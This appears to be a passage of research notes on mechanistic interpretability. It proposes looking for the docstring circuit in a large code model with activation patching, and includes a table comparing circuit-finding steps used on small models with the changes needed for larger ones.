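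Nobody seems to have looked for the docstring circuit in a code model with billions of parameters. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists it only for the four-layer toy model, and later tests of the circuit also used that model. The closest attempt is Khadka's automated search in GPT-2 small, but its example prompt doesn't isolate name matching.

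The first experiment, patching the residual stream after each of 32 layers at each of about 40 tokens, would take only around 1,300 runs per prompt. With the longer docstring prompts, it would show whether information about `size` still moves to the last `param` and to `shape` in the definition. MLPs and redundant heads would make the next steps harder, so it would be worth patching in both directions.

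The table sets the steps used on small models against the work on larger ones.

| Step | What carried over | What needed changing | What these studies did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Templates with one clear next token | Comments or language tags to rule out other continuations | Parenthesis errors in ordinary code |
| Scoring | Comparing the right answer with a close alternative | Adding up probabilities over groups of tokens when the answer is a language | Whether a circuit repeats the model's own mistakes |
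| Finding components | Ablating and patching whole heads | Limiting the number of candidates, or keeping every MLP | Each connection between components |
| Labelling heads | Reading attention patterns | Adding each head's direct effect on the logits | How head 30.0 gets the number of open parentheses |
| Checking a circuit | Faithfulness and random sets | Trying several size limits, and matching random sets by layer | Random sets that also match the mix of heads and MLPs |
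| Docstring completion | The prompts and patching methods could be reused | Argument names that are single tokens in the new model | The circuit itself in a large code model |
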